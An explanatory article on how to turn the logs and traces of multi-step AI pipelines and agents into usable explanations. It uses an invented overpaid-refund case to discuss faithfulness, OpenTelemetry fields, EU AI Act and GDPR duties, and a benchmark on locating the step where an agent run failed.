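# Explaining the decisions of multi-step AI pipelines: from logs and traces to usable answers

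## What a trace records and what an explanation adds

An AI pipeline is a chain of steps in which later steps use the output of earlier ones. A step may be a call to a language model, a search in a document store, a request to another program (a "tool") or a hand-off to a person. A run is one execution of the pipeline, from the initial request to the outcome.

In some pipelines a programmer fixes the order of the steps, while in others, usually called agents, a language model works towards a goal and picks the next step itself. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system built around a language model, with memory, tools and a loop of action and feedback that let it change things in the world. The steps of each run have to be recorded, because an agent may take a different route every time and nobody can tell from the program alone which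 one it took.

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models, because one click on a web page can pass through many separate services. Much of their vocabulary comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides common tools for recording what software does. In OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, a log is a timestamped message from some part of a system, which need not belong to any particular request. A metric is a number that summarizes activity over a period of time, such as an error rate. A span records the name, timing and other details of one unit of work, and a trace joins the spans of a single request. For a pipeline, a trace is the ordered record of a run's steps, with whatever inputs, outputs and other data someone chose to store. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extend the same format to the calls that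 agents make.

Observability is the ability to find out what a system did, and what state it was in, from the data it emits. The term comes from control theory, where it measures how well one can infer a system's internal state from its outputs. OpenTelemetry's practical test is whether developers can investigate a new problem without having to record more data first.

### The refund case

Take an invented case. In December 2026 a customer complains to an online shop that an order worth €200 arrived late. Under the shop's current policy a late delivery earns a refund of 20%, which makes €40. Last year's policy gave the full price back, and the old document still sits in the store that the shop's pipeline searches. The run leaves this trace:

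| Step | Input | Output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Classify message | Customer's complaint | "Late delivery" | Success |
| 2. Retrieve policy | Search: "refund late delivery" | Refund policy, 2025 edition: "full refund" | Success |
| 3. Decide refund | Complaint, order value €200, policy text | Refund 100%: €200 | Success |
| 4. Pay | €200 to customer | Payment complete | Success |
| 5. Write confirmation | Complaint, amount €200 | Email to customer | Success |

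The shop has paid five times the right amount, but the status column doesn't show it. This is normal, because in OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a span's default status means only that the operation finished without an error, such as a server failing to answer. The search at step 2 ran and returned a document, so it has the default status.

A reader who knows that the shop changed its policy will notice "2025 edition" in a table of five rows, but the record contains neither the current policy nor the figure of €40. It also holds limited information about how the steps are linked. A span can carry the identifier of the span that called it, which shows which step ran inside another but not which step's content changed the outcome.

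### Why €200 rather than €40?

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and his first major finding is that such questions are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened (the "fact") rather than another that they expected (the "foil").

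Which answers are useful depends on the foil. In one of Miller's examples, Elizabeth opens a door, and someone explains that she was hot. This satisfies a person who expected the door to stay shut, but not one who wonders why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since the heat would explain either action. "Because the parcel was late" has the same problem in the refund case. It explains why the shop paid something, but a finance clerk who expected €40 already knows that late parcels earn refunds. She needs to know how the actual run differed from the one she expected, and the two first differ at the policy document.

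Contrasts can also be between two cases or two points in time. Why did this customer get €200 when her neighbour got €40 for the same delay? Why did the pipeline pay €40 on Monday and €200 on Tuesday? To answer either question, the investigator needs to look at a second trace.

Not everyone accepts that every explanation is contrastive. Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that some questions concern a plain fact, with no foil, and call for an unbroken causal chain, which is much closer to what a trace offers. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher Ruben, who doubts that causal explanations must be contrastive and thinks older theories could handle them if they were. The dispute probably matters less for pipelines than in philosophy. People who question a decision usually had another one in mind, and explaining one case is easier than explaining the whole system.

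Once the foil is clear, an explanation needs a cause, and the test for a cause is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had one thing been different. (The foil is an alternative to the outcome, whereas a counterfactual changes the suspected cause.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) sets out the philosopher James Woodward's exact form of this idea, in which C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability distribution of E. The intervention must affect E only through C, as in a randomised experiment. Probability matters here because a language model can give different outputs to the same input. Sometimes the most anyone can establish is that the old policy made a full refund much more likely.

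An explanation in Woodward's sense answers "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", so it leaves out whatever makes no difference to the outcome. A man who takes birth control pills does not become pregnant, but the pills don't explain this, because he would not have become pregnant without them. In the refund run, the policy edition is a cause of the overpayment if step 3 would have decided on €40 given the 2026 policy and everything else as before. The wording of the email at step 5 is not a cause, because the shop had already paid. By this test, the label from step 1 is also a cause of the payment, since the shop would have paid nothing if step 1 had labelled the message "question about opening hours". But the label doesn't answer the clerk's question, because the foil was €40 and a wrong label would have led to €0.

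Every one of these what-ifs concerns a run that never took place. A trace holds the one that did.

Even with a foil, an event has more causes than people want to hear. Miller found that people rarely expect the complete cause and instead pick one or two. Michael Strevens, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, proposes starting with all the causal influences and discarding those that do not affect whether the event occurs. An explanation of a broken window can then leave out the exact pattern of the shards, and an explanation of the refund can leave out the response times and most of the complaint's wording. Strevens also lets an explainer take part of the story for granted, so the clerk can say that step 3 applies whatever policy it receives without explaining how.

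Craver regards an account that omits relevant parts of a mechanism as only a sketch, while critics reply that omission can improve an explanation. In practice, how much detail to include depends on who is asking. An engineer may want to know why the date on the document did not affect the model's output at step 3, and an explanation that treats the model as a closed box leaves out the detail she needs.

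Miller describes explanation as social because the explainer fits the answer to what the other person already believes. For AI, he concludes that extracting and displaying a causal chain is causal attribution, but not necessarily explanation, because a lay user often cannot interpret the chain. Here, an explanation of a pipeline's decision answers a particular "why this rather than that?", is true of the system, and is usable by the person who asked, who may be an engineer or a customer with a legal right to reasons.

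### Faithful and plausible accounts

Suppose the clerk shows the confirmation email to a language model and asks why the shop paid €200. The model answers that the delay was serious and the order large, so a full refund was fair. This explanation reads well but is false, because the old policy would have produced a full refund for any late order, whatever its size.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the decision. They were writing about single language-processing models, but in a pipeline that process also includes the documents, tools and code. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's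 reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge will rely on it. The shop faces a smaller risk of the same kind. If the clerk believes the story about the serious delay, the old policy stays in the store and the next late parcel costs too much again.

Asking people whether an explanation seems faithful does little to establish that it is. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone able to judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An improvement in users' decisions is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with its help, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides.

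They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful the explanation is and for which cases. For example, "The pipeline used last year's policy" is faithful about which policy was used but leaves out everything that happened inside the model at step 3.

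A justification, in the usage Miller adopts, gives reasons why a decision is good, without necessarily describing how the decision came about. "Full refunds keep customers loyal" might be a sound justification for paying €200, but it doesn't explain how this run reached that decision.

### From one prediction to a trajectory

Most methods for explaining machine learning were developed for systems that make one prediction at a time. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) write such a system as y = f(x), where a fixed mapping f turns an input x into an output y. Explaining y means finding which parts of x mattered. SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods, score each feature of the input. In a test that involved classifying job advertisements as IT or non-IT, the ranking of features under small disturbances was fairly stable for a simple statistical model (a rank correlation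 of 0.86) and less stable for a small neural network (0.61).

For an agent they replace the single mapping with a trajectory:

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

Here s_t is the internal state at step t, a_t is the action, and o_t is the observation the action returns. In the refund run, the first state contains the complaint. The search at step 2 is an action, and the text of the 2025 policy is the observation it returns. That text becomes part of the state the pipeline uses to choose its action at step 3. Success or failure is a property of the whole sequence.

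The two settings differ in what is being evaluated, not in how much computing happens inside the system. Chaduvula and colleagues count even a model with many internal iterations as static if one judges only its single prediction. An analyst could therefore treat the refund pipeline as y = f(x), with the complaint as x and the amount as y. The scores would then fall on words in the complaint, presumably on "late". The policy edition would get no score, because it entered halfway through as an observation and is not part of x.

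The analyst might instead score the inputs of step 3, which include the policy text, and the words "full refund" would score highest. That result is correct but doesn't answer the clerk's question of how those words got there. The decision at step 3 was reasonable given its inputs. Zhu and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which an error at one step may constrain the reasoning two steps later, influence the choice of tool at step four, and appear as a failure only at step seven. Each action along the way can have a correct local explanation even though none of these explains why the run failed.

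Treating the steps themselves as features creates a different problem. SHAP calculates its scores by comparing the results for every possible subset of the features, and n features have 2ⁿ subsets. Five steps therefore have 32 subsets, most of which are not working pipelines. Without step 3, for example, there is no amount to pay. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method cannot meaningfully divide credit among parts that depend on each other so tightly.

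Chaduvula and colleagues think the better question for an agent is why it took this action now, given its state and the alternatives open to it. The foil, meaning the alternative the person had in mind, can also be larger. For a classifier it is another label, but *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) notes that in planning it can be any whole plan. If a clerk expected the pipeline to pass large refunds to a colleague before paying, her foil is a different plan, and an explanation based on changing the amount at step 3 would not answer her question.

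### How far a good trace goes

Many people who build these systems would distinguish less sharply between traces and explanations. OpenTelemetry lists "Why is this happening?" among the questions that observability helps to answer. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026), a manifesto for research on software services that use agents, combines "explainable" and "auditable" in a single principle and proposes to meet it by recording execution traces and a provenance graph that connects the user's goal to the plans, data sources, tool calls, approvals and final actions.

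Nobody would suspect the policy without the second row of the refund trace. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for building explanations from the trace alone. The method splits the user's goal into separate requirements. At each step, it records whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled, and whether the agent's statements or tool outputs in the trace provide evidence that it is. Each "yes" must point to a place in the trace, and the method marks an action as a mismatch if it treats a requirement as settled without such evidence. A language model then turns these records into a short account for readers who could not work through the raw trace. Human and automated judges rated these accounts more faithful and more complete than those of a model given only the trace and a request to explain it.

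In that result, "faithful" means faithful to the trace. Vineis and colleagues say they do not try to assess whether the agent's final answer is correct. The decision in the refund run would probably count as well supported in their report, because a tool did return a policy that grants a full refund.

For simple deterministic steps, the trace can be explanation enough. Step 4 is ordinary code that pays the sum it receives. It paid €200 because step 3 passed it €200, and anyone with the code can work out what it would have done with €40. *Your Agent's Audit Log Records Everything Except the Reason*, a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, makes the same point about conventional software, where a reader can follow the branches from the inputs to the result. It then describes an agent that refused a refund, where the engineer has every prompt, tool call and retrieved passage but still cannot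 say why the agent refused. The example is only an illustration, but step 3 of the refund run is similar, because its trace contains what the model received and what it answered, with no readable rule in between. The trace supports a good guess that the 2026 policy would have led to €40, but testing that guess requires running the step again with the other document.

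## Deciding whose question has to be answered

Whether that test is worth running depends on who wants to know. A manager who must decide tonight whether to switch off automatic refunds can act without the result, but a programmer about to rewrite step 3 needs it, because step 3 may not need rewriting if the old policy was the cause.

At least four people could ask about the refund run. The developer who maintains the pipeline wants to know what to change. The operator, who is responsible for it from day to day, wants to know whether to stop it. The customer wants to know what would have changed her refund and how she can object. An auditor wants to know whether the pipeline had authority to make the payment and followed the shop's rules. *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey by Raza, Radwan and colleagues, uses a slightly different list: end users, developers, auditors, regulators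 and third parties, with no separate category for operators.

### Four answers about one refund

A developer could use this answer: "Step 3 followed the policy it received, which was the 2025 edition. The search at step 2 should skip expired policies." To write it, someone needs the exact text that went into step 3 and the list of documents that the search considered, with their rankings and dates of validity. The list matters because the old policy could have ranked first for two reasons. A date filter solves the problem if the store also held the 2026 edition and the search ranked it second, but if nobody loaded the 2026 edition, the filter would leave step 3 with no policy. The developer also needs the re-run of step 3, since her answer assumes that the new policy would have led to €40.

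For the operator, the cause matters less than the size of the damage. A useful answer for her might be to stop automatic payments for late deliveries tonight, leave other refunds running, and restart the payments when a test complaint gets a 20% refund. She needs to know how many other runs retrieved the 2025 edition, whether other kinds of refund have the same fault, how many late-delivery complaints arrive each day, and whether the shop can recover the money. None of this is in the trace of a single run. If thirty such complaints arrived daily, all for €200 orders, the shop would lose 30 × €160 = €4,800 a day, so leaving payments on during a week-long diagnosis would cost €33,600. With one complaint a month, she might reasonably leave the pipeline on and check those refunds by hand.

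The customer will probably ask for an explanation only when the shop notices the mistake and asks for €160 of her €200 refund back. A usable answer would be: "We paid €200 because our system used last year's refund policy. Under the current policy, we refund 20% of the price of a late order, which is €40 for yours. If we showed you the old policy when you ordered, you can keep the full refund. If you send us the page or email, a member of staff will decide." Writing this answer requires the delivery record, the current policy, the terms that the shop displayed at checkout, and the name of someone who can change the decision. The answer leaves out the search and its date filter because she can't do anything about them. It includes one condition that would change the outcome, which she can check herself.

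Suppose the shop's rules require a colleague to approve any refund above €100. The answer for the auditor is then, "The payment was €160 more than the policy in force allowed. It also exceeded the pipeline's limit, and the shop has no record of an approval." The payment broke the rules whether step 3 followed an old policy or ignored a new one, so the auditor can finish before the developer does. But the auditor needs the policy that applied on that day, the rule that sets the limit, a record of who gave the pipeline access to payments, and any approvals, which may be in somebody's email. An empty approval field in the trace would prove little, because a manager may have agreed by phone.

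Zinner (2026), in *The Agent Runtime Has to Become Inspectable*, imagines a compliance office asking an engineer who approved an agent's action. Her trace records every model call and tool call but nothing about permission. Zinner distinguishes records of activity from records of authority. The refund trace has the same gap, since none of its five rows contains a spending limit or an approver.

Raza and colleagues propose a "Minimal Explanation Packet", a standard record meant to support several kinds of transparency at once. Using one record for all four people seems sensible, as all four answers draw on the policy edition. Giving them all the same answer is harder. For example, the auditor may want to compare this refund with those of other customers, whose details the shop can't send to this customer.

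### Logging and explaining under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties to keep records and to explain decisions. Both concern "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes Annex III as covering uses such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and Annex I as covering AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation. The Act also distinguishes the provider, which supplies a system, from the deployer, which uses it under its own authority.

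| Article | Who has the duty | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Same dates |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs for at least six months | Same dates |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain a decision to an affected person who asks | 2 August 2026 (Annex III only) |

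Article 12, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, gives three purposes for the logs: to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor its operation. These purposes suit the operator and, to some extent, the auditor, but they do not include telling an applicant why she was turned down. *Record keeping*, aai-institute's guide to the Act, includes suspending use of a system and reporting serious incidents among deployers' other duties. These duties also fit the operator's question.

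Under Article 86, as worded in RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer need only have decided "on the basis of" the system's output, so the right can still apply when a human made the decision.

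A company can meet its duty to keep logs and still fail its duty to explain a decision, because even perfect logs aren't an explanation and they may be deleted before someone asks for one. Prighter's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* gives six months as the minimum retention period, though other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. The first paragraph of Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting an explanation, so a deployer that deletes its logs after six months could receive a request in the seventh month that it can't answer truthfully.

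The dates in the table reflect *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, which in July 2026 postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Those sections contain all three logging articles. Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, is in Chapter IX and kept the Act's general date. In December 2026 that right therefore formally applies, but the logging duties don't yet.

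It is unclear how useful the right is before December 2027. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed Section 1. Under a transitional rule that the Omnibus also rewrote, high-risk systems already in use when Chapter III starts to apply come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A deployer could argue from either point that nobody can claim an explanation under Article 86 yet. A claimant could reply that the legislators chose which parts to postpone and did not postpone Article 86.

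According to an opinion article from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, Article 86 will probably have limited effect anyway, because it covers only high-risk systems and data protection law already provides an equivalent right. The consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, is more hopeful. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it insists that explanations must let consumers challenge decisions effectively. A court judgment on a mobile phone contract has already established that the data protection right serves this purpose.

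### Why a formula or a list of steps is not enough

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When the GDPR allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, Article 22(3) lets them demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

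In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide what that phrase means. A phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, identified as CK in the judgment, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting".

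According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information CK received presented her as having very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had found her not creditworthy. The court asked an expert what CK would need. His list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. He also wanted her to have a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

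The CJEU instead held that the main purpose of the information is to let a person use her rights to express a view and contest the decision, which she can't do without understanding the reasons. It concluded that she has "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough.

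The second half of that ruling matters most for pipelines. A trace is a detailed description of the steps, and a company that answered CK's request by exporting one would presumably fail for the same reason as a company that sent her an equation. The trace is still useful, because the explanation must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", and it is hard to see how a company could establish those without records. The word "actually" also adds a requirement close to faithfulness. If the Vienna court's suspicion was right, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how the real assessment reached its result, and why that result differed from the one it had sent to CK.

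The CJEU wanted the person to understand which of her personal data the process used. It also suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual answer, telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This suits credit scoring, where most of what matters is information about the applicant, but it suits the refund case less well. "With an order of €100 you would have received €100" is a true statement about the customer's data, but it does not reveal the old policy. When the cause entered the pipeline as a document, a counterfactual about personal data can be correct and still leave that cause out. The company would then have to rely on the wider duty to explain the principles it applied.

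### When an earlier score is the decision

Like CK's refusal, the CJEU's *Case C-634/21* (2023) involved two companies, and it settled which of them owes the explanation. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, named in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scores the probability that someone will, for example, repay a loan. It told OQ her score and outlined its method in broad terms, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

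That defence would work for almost any supplier in a chain. Article 22 applies only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The difficulty in the SCHUFA case was whether a score is itself a decision. According to the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023), nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that a refusal of credit was the kind of decision the article covers.

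The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a later party "draws strongly" on that score. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and it relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The judges' main practical argument was that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would be left without an explanation of her score. She could demand one only from the bank, which generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. The ruling puts the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which does know. It also means that SCHUFA's scoring now needs one of the grounds on which the GDPR permits automated decisions: necessity for a contract, authorisation by law, or explicit consent.

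The judgment sets no percentage for "strongly," and the finding about "almost all cases" came from the German court, so another case could be decided on different facts. If a lender approved a third of the applicants with low scores after looking at their documents, the agency would have a much better argument that the lender decides. For a pipeline with an outside supplier, the useful evidence is therefore a comparison over many runs of what the supplier's model recommended and what finally happened. This comparison shows who may have to answer, but not how to divide a score numerically among several models.

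Inside a single company the legal gap mostly disappears, because the company holds all the data and has to give the answer whichever step went wrong. But if a clerk signs whatever the model recommends, asking the clerk for the reasons will still reveal very little.

### Secrecy, cost and gaming

Both credit agencies pleaded trade secrets. The CJEU accepted that such secrets deserve protection, but not that they justify refusing all information. A company that considers part of an explanation secret must give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, because the interests must be weighed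 case by case. Companies therefore need to have the details ready even if they consider them secret.

Arguments about cost have had more mixed results. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the CJEU held that the complexity of the processing does not release a company from its duty to explain. Complexity isn't quite the same as expense, but a company with a long chain of models would usually argue both. EU legislators were more sympathetic, citing the risk of a significant increase in implementation costs as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, along with late standards and late national authorities. The postponement delayed the logging duties but didn't change the GDPR right to an explanation, so a company that saves money by logging less in 2027 may have to spend more on producing explanations.

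The last objection is that people who know why a system refused them will learn to game it. The CJEU did not address this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The strength of the objection probably depends on what people would change in response to the explanation. If a lender tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with €2,000 less debt, she may pay off the debt, which is what the lender wants. If the shop tells customers that step 1 looks for the word "late", some of them will write "late" about parcels that came on time. The first explanation describes a fact that the decision ought to depend on, while the second describes a weakness in how the pipeline detects such facts. The developer needs the second explanation, but the customer has little use for it. The shop could also reduce the risk by checking the delivery record instead of trusting the complaint.

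### Writing the question down

The question is best settled before anyone opens the trace, because people who start with the data tend to choose a question they can answer from it. In the refund case, that question is which document the search returned, and the answer is useful mainly to the developer. The following procedure should take a few minutes for a simple case. The examples are for the customer the shop has asked to return €160.

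1. Name the person who is asking and what she will do with the answer. *The customer will either return the money or object.*
2. Write down the outcome and the alternative she had in mind, with the date and the number of the run. If she mentioned no alternative, ask her. *Why is she due €40 rather than the €200 that the shop paid?*
3. Identify who took the decision, and any earlier party whose output it followed in nearly all cases. *The shop took it alone, so no supplier holds part of the answer.*
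4. List the data that the answer needs and who holds each item, and have them suspend any automatic deletion. *The web team has the terms shown at checkout, and the warehouse has the delivery date.*
5. Write down the suspected answer and what would prove it wrong. *The shop believes the 2026 policy applies. If the checkout page still displayed the 2025 edition, it doesn't.*
6. Note the deadline, what the person may not see, and who decides if she disputes that. *Other customers' refunds stay out of the reply, and the head of customer service handles objections.*

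## Choosing what to record at each step

Asking who holds each item only works if somebody saved it. Months after the run, nobody can recover from the model the text that step 3 received, and the shop may have edited its policy page. A developer therefore has to choose what to store before she knows what people will ask.

The questions are fairly predictable, though, and seven kinds of data cover most of those about the refund:

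1. The exact context the model saw, meaning the instructions, earlier messages and documents as the pipeline sent them. The refund trace has only "complaint, order value €200, policy text", so a reader can't tell whether the pipeline cut the policy off after the first page.
2. The documents that the search found, with their editions, dates of validity and ranks, including those that the pipeline didn't use.
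3. The arguments and result of each tool call, such as the amount and the account number that went to the payment service.
4. The versions of the model and the prompt, along with settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies.
5. The options open at that step. A clerk who asks why the pipeline didn't pass the case to a colleague first needs to know whether it could.
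6. The authority for the action: the permission, the spending limit and any approval.
7. Whatever else a replay needs, such as the version of the code, the agent's memory and the contents of the order database at that moment. (A replay restores a run to an earlier state and lets it continue.)

In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and set a similarly strict standard for some of these items. By their criteria, a system logs inputs and results only if it keeps the content, so timestamps and a status such as "success" don't count. An agent's name counts as permission information only if the log also holds the permission or limit that decides whether the action is allowed. They warn that even detailed logs may not provide sufficient evidence. For example, the refund trace could include every server's response time and still lack the edition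 of the policy.

### What OpenTelemetry leaves optional

In OpenTelemetry's format, each of the refund run's five steps would be a span under one parent span for the whole complaint. The language model call would be a child of step 3. Steps 2 and 3 would be siblings, with no link to show that the policy text passed from step 2 to step 3.

The fields inside a span matter more for explanation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives them standard names, so that one company's software can read another's traces, and sets how strongly it expects each one. In the April 2026 version, the type of operation and the model's provider are required. The name of the requested model is required if available, while temperature and the number of tokens (roughly, pieces of words) are only recommended. Most of what an explanation needs is "opt-in", so it is missing unless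 a developer switches it on:

- the system instructions, the messages sent to the model and its replies
- the search query and the retrieved documents
- the arguments and results of tool calls
- the definitions of the tools that the model could have used

With the default settings, the refund trace would show that steps 1 and 3 called a particular model, that step 2 searched the policy store and that step 4 ran a payment tool. It would also include each call's duration in seconds and token count, but not the complaint, the label "late delivery", the policy or the €200.

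Even with everything switched on, the record has gaps. Each retrieved document should have at least an identifier and a relevance score, but OpenTelemetry doesn't require a version. If the shop replaced the 2025 policy with the 2026 one under the same identifier, the records of runs before and after the change could look the same. The fields for model calls, searches and tools also don't include a spending limit or an approver, but the shop can add its own fields for both.

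The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry labels both them and its companion rules for agents "Development". A notice on the old page, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, sends readers to a separate repository. That repository had no official release by 21 August 2026, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry. OpenTelemetry also told makers of existing recording tools not to change the version they use by default, so two tools in one pipeline may give the same item different names. It is worth storing the version of the conventions with each trace.

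### How much the missing inputs matter

The best evidence for recording more comes from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026). They built TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs, and measured how well a language model could find the fault when parts of the record were missing.

The runs came from three systems. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, accounted for 85 failures. Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team, accounted for 91, and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software, accounted for 44. The first two worked on questions that required web research and other tools, and SWE-Agent worked on real programming problems.

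Chen and colleagues sent every model request through a small intermediary program, which let them save the request and reply without changing the agents. For each step, they kept the agent's name, complete input, output and any available tool logs. For each run, they also kept what they call metadata: the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and code. They supplied a working copy of each system so others could rerun it.

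Three experienced developers then marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which Chen and colleagues define as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. Under this definition, the first mistake isn't always decisive. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent is supposed to check it, the run can still recover until the checker misses the error, so the checker's step is decisive.

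A language model, GPT-4o, tried to match those labels. In one set-up it read the whole trace at once. In the other, the "agentic" one, it could look through the outputs and open the full record of any step it chose. In both cases it also knew the correct answer to the task or, for programming tasks, whether the tests had passed. The scores are the share of runs in which it named the right agent or exactly the right step:

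| Record available | Whole trace: agent | Whole trace: step | Agentic: agent | Agentic: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No metadata | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Neither | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

For the agentic reader, removing both inputs and metadata cut step accuracy from 0.30 to 0.17 and agent accuracy from 0.66 to 0.54. (Chen and colleagues' headline figure of 76% is the relative gain from 0.17 to 0.30, not the size of the drop.) Removing inputs alone lowered step accuracy by 11 percentage points, and removing metadata alone lowered it by 7. Metadata probably gives more accuracy for the storage it takes, though, because the shop can store its prompts and code once per version instead of once per run.

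The refund run shows why it helps to record inputs. A reader who has only the outputs sees a 100% refund at step 3 and will probably blame that step. If she also has the input, she sees that step 3 received a policy that read "full refund". Chen and colleagues criticize an earlier benchmark, Who&When, for storing agents' outputs but not their inputs.

Even with the full record, the agentic reader named the wrong step in about 70% of runs. Replay helped only slightly. With replay, the model proposed up to three suspect steps and what each should have produced. The system ran again up to the suspect step, the intermediary program changed the step's input to steer it away from the mistake, and the model checked whether the next three steps improved. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, and agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%. Without the correct answer to the task, which a company often won't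 have, step accuracy was 26.1% from the record alone and 27.6% with replay.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably do better. The reference answers are also somewhat uncertain, because the three developers did not always agree at first. Before they settled their differences, their Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps.

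Chen and colleagues removed inputs and metadata in bulk, which is a bigger limitation for anyone choosing which fields to record. Their results are good evidence for keeping inputs, but they don't show whether the retrieved documents mattered more than the instructions. They didn't test document versions or permissions, so the case for recording those rests on the questions people ask.

### Linking results to their sources

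A log lists steps in chronological order. When several agents work at once, the step just before a bad decision may have nothing to do with it. A provenance graph records which data each step used and produced, so a reader doesn't have to infer these dependencies from the order.

The usual vocabulary comes from W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the body that sets many of the web's technical rules. It has three basic types: entities, which are things such as documents and decisions; activities, which use and produce entities; and agents, which bear some responsibility for what happens. An agent in this sense can be a person, a company or a piece of software. Part of the refund run would look like this:

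| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | used | Complaint |
| Step 3 | used | Refund policy, 2025 edition |
| Step 3 | generated | Decision to refund €200 |
| Step 4 | used | Decision to refund €200 |
| Refund policy, 2026 edition | revision of | Refund policy, 2025 edition |
| Payment service | acted on behalf of | Finance department |

The clerk can start from the €200 decision and work back to the 2025 policy, where the revision link leads to a newer edition. If all runs share one graph, the operator can trace the 2025 policy forward to every refund that depended on it. Searching the logs for "2025 edition" would find the steps that received the document, but not later steps that received only those steps' results. The auditor can follow the last row to find whose authority the payment service was using, and should then ask that department what limit it had set.

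A graph is probably not worth the effort for a single run with five steps, but it becomes more useful when later decisions depend on earlier ones. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes a metal 3D printer for which an agent chooses settings layer by layer. The agent takes its earlier decisions into account, so one error can spread through a print with thousands of layers. With the paper's graph, a scientist can trace a faulty decision back to the prompt, the simulation or the original sensor reading, and forward to the layers it affected. The paper demonstrates these searches on a workflow that imitates the printing process, but doesn't report how often they find the real cause.

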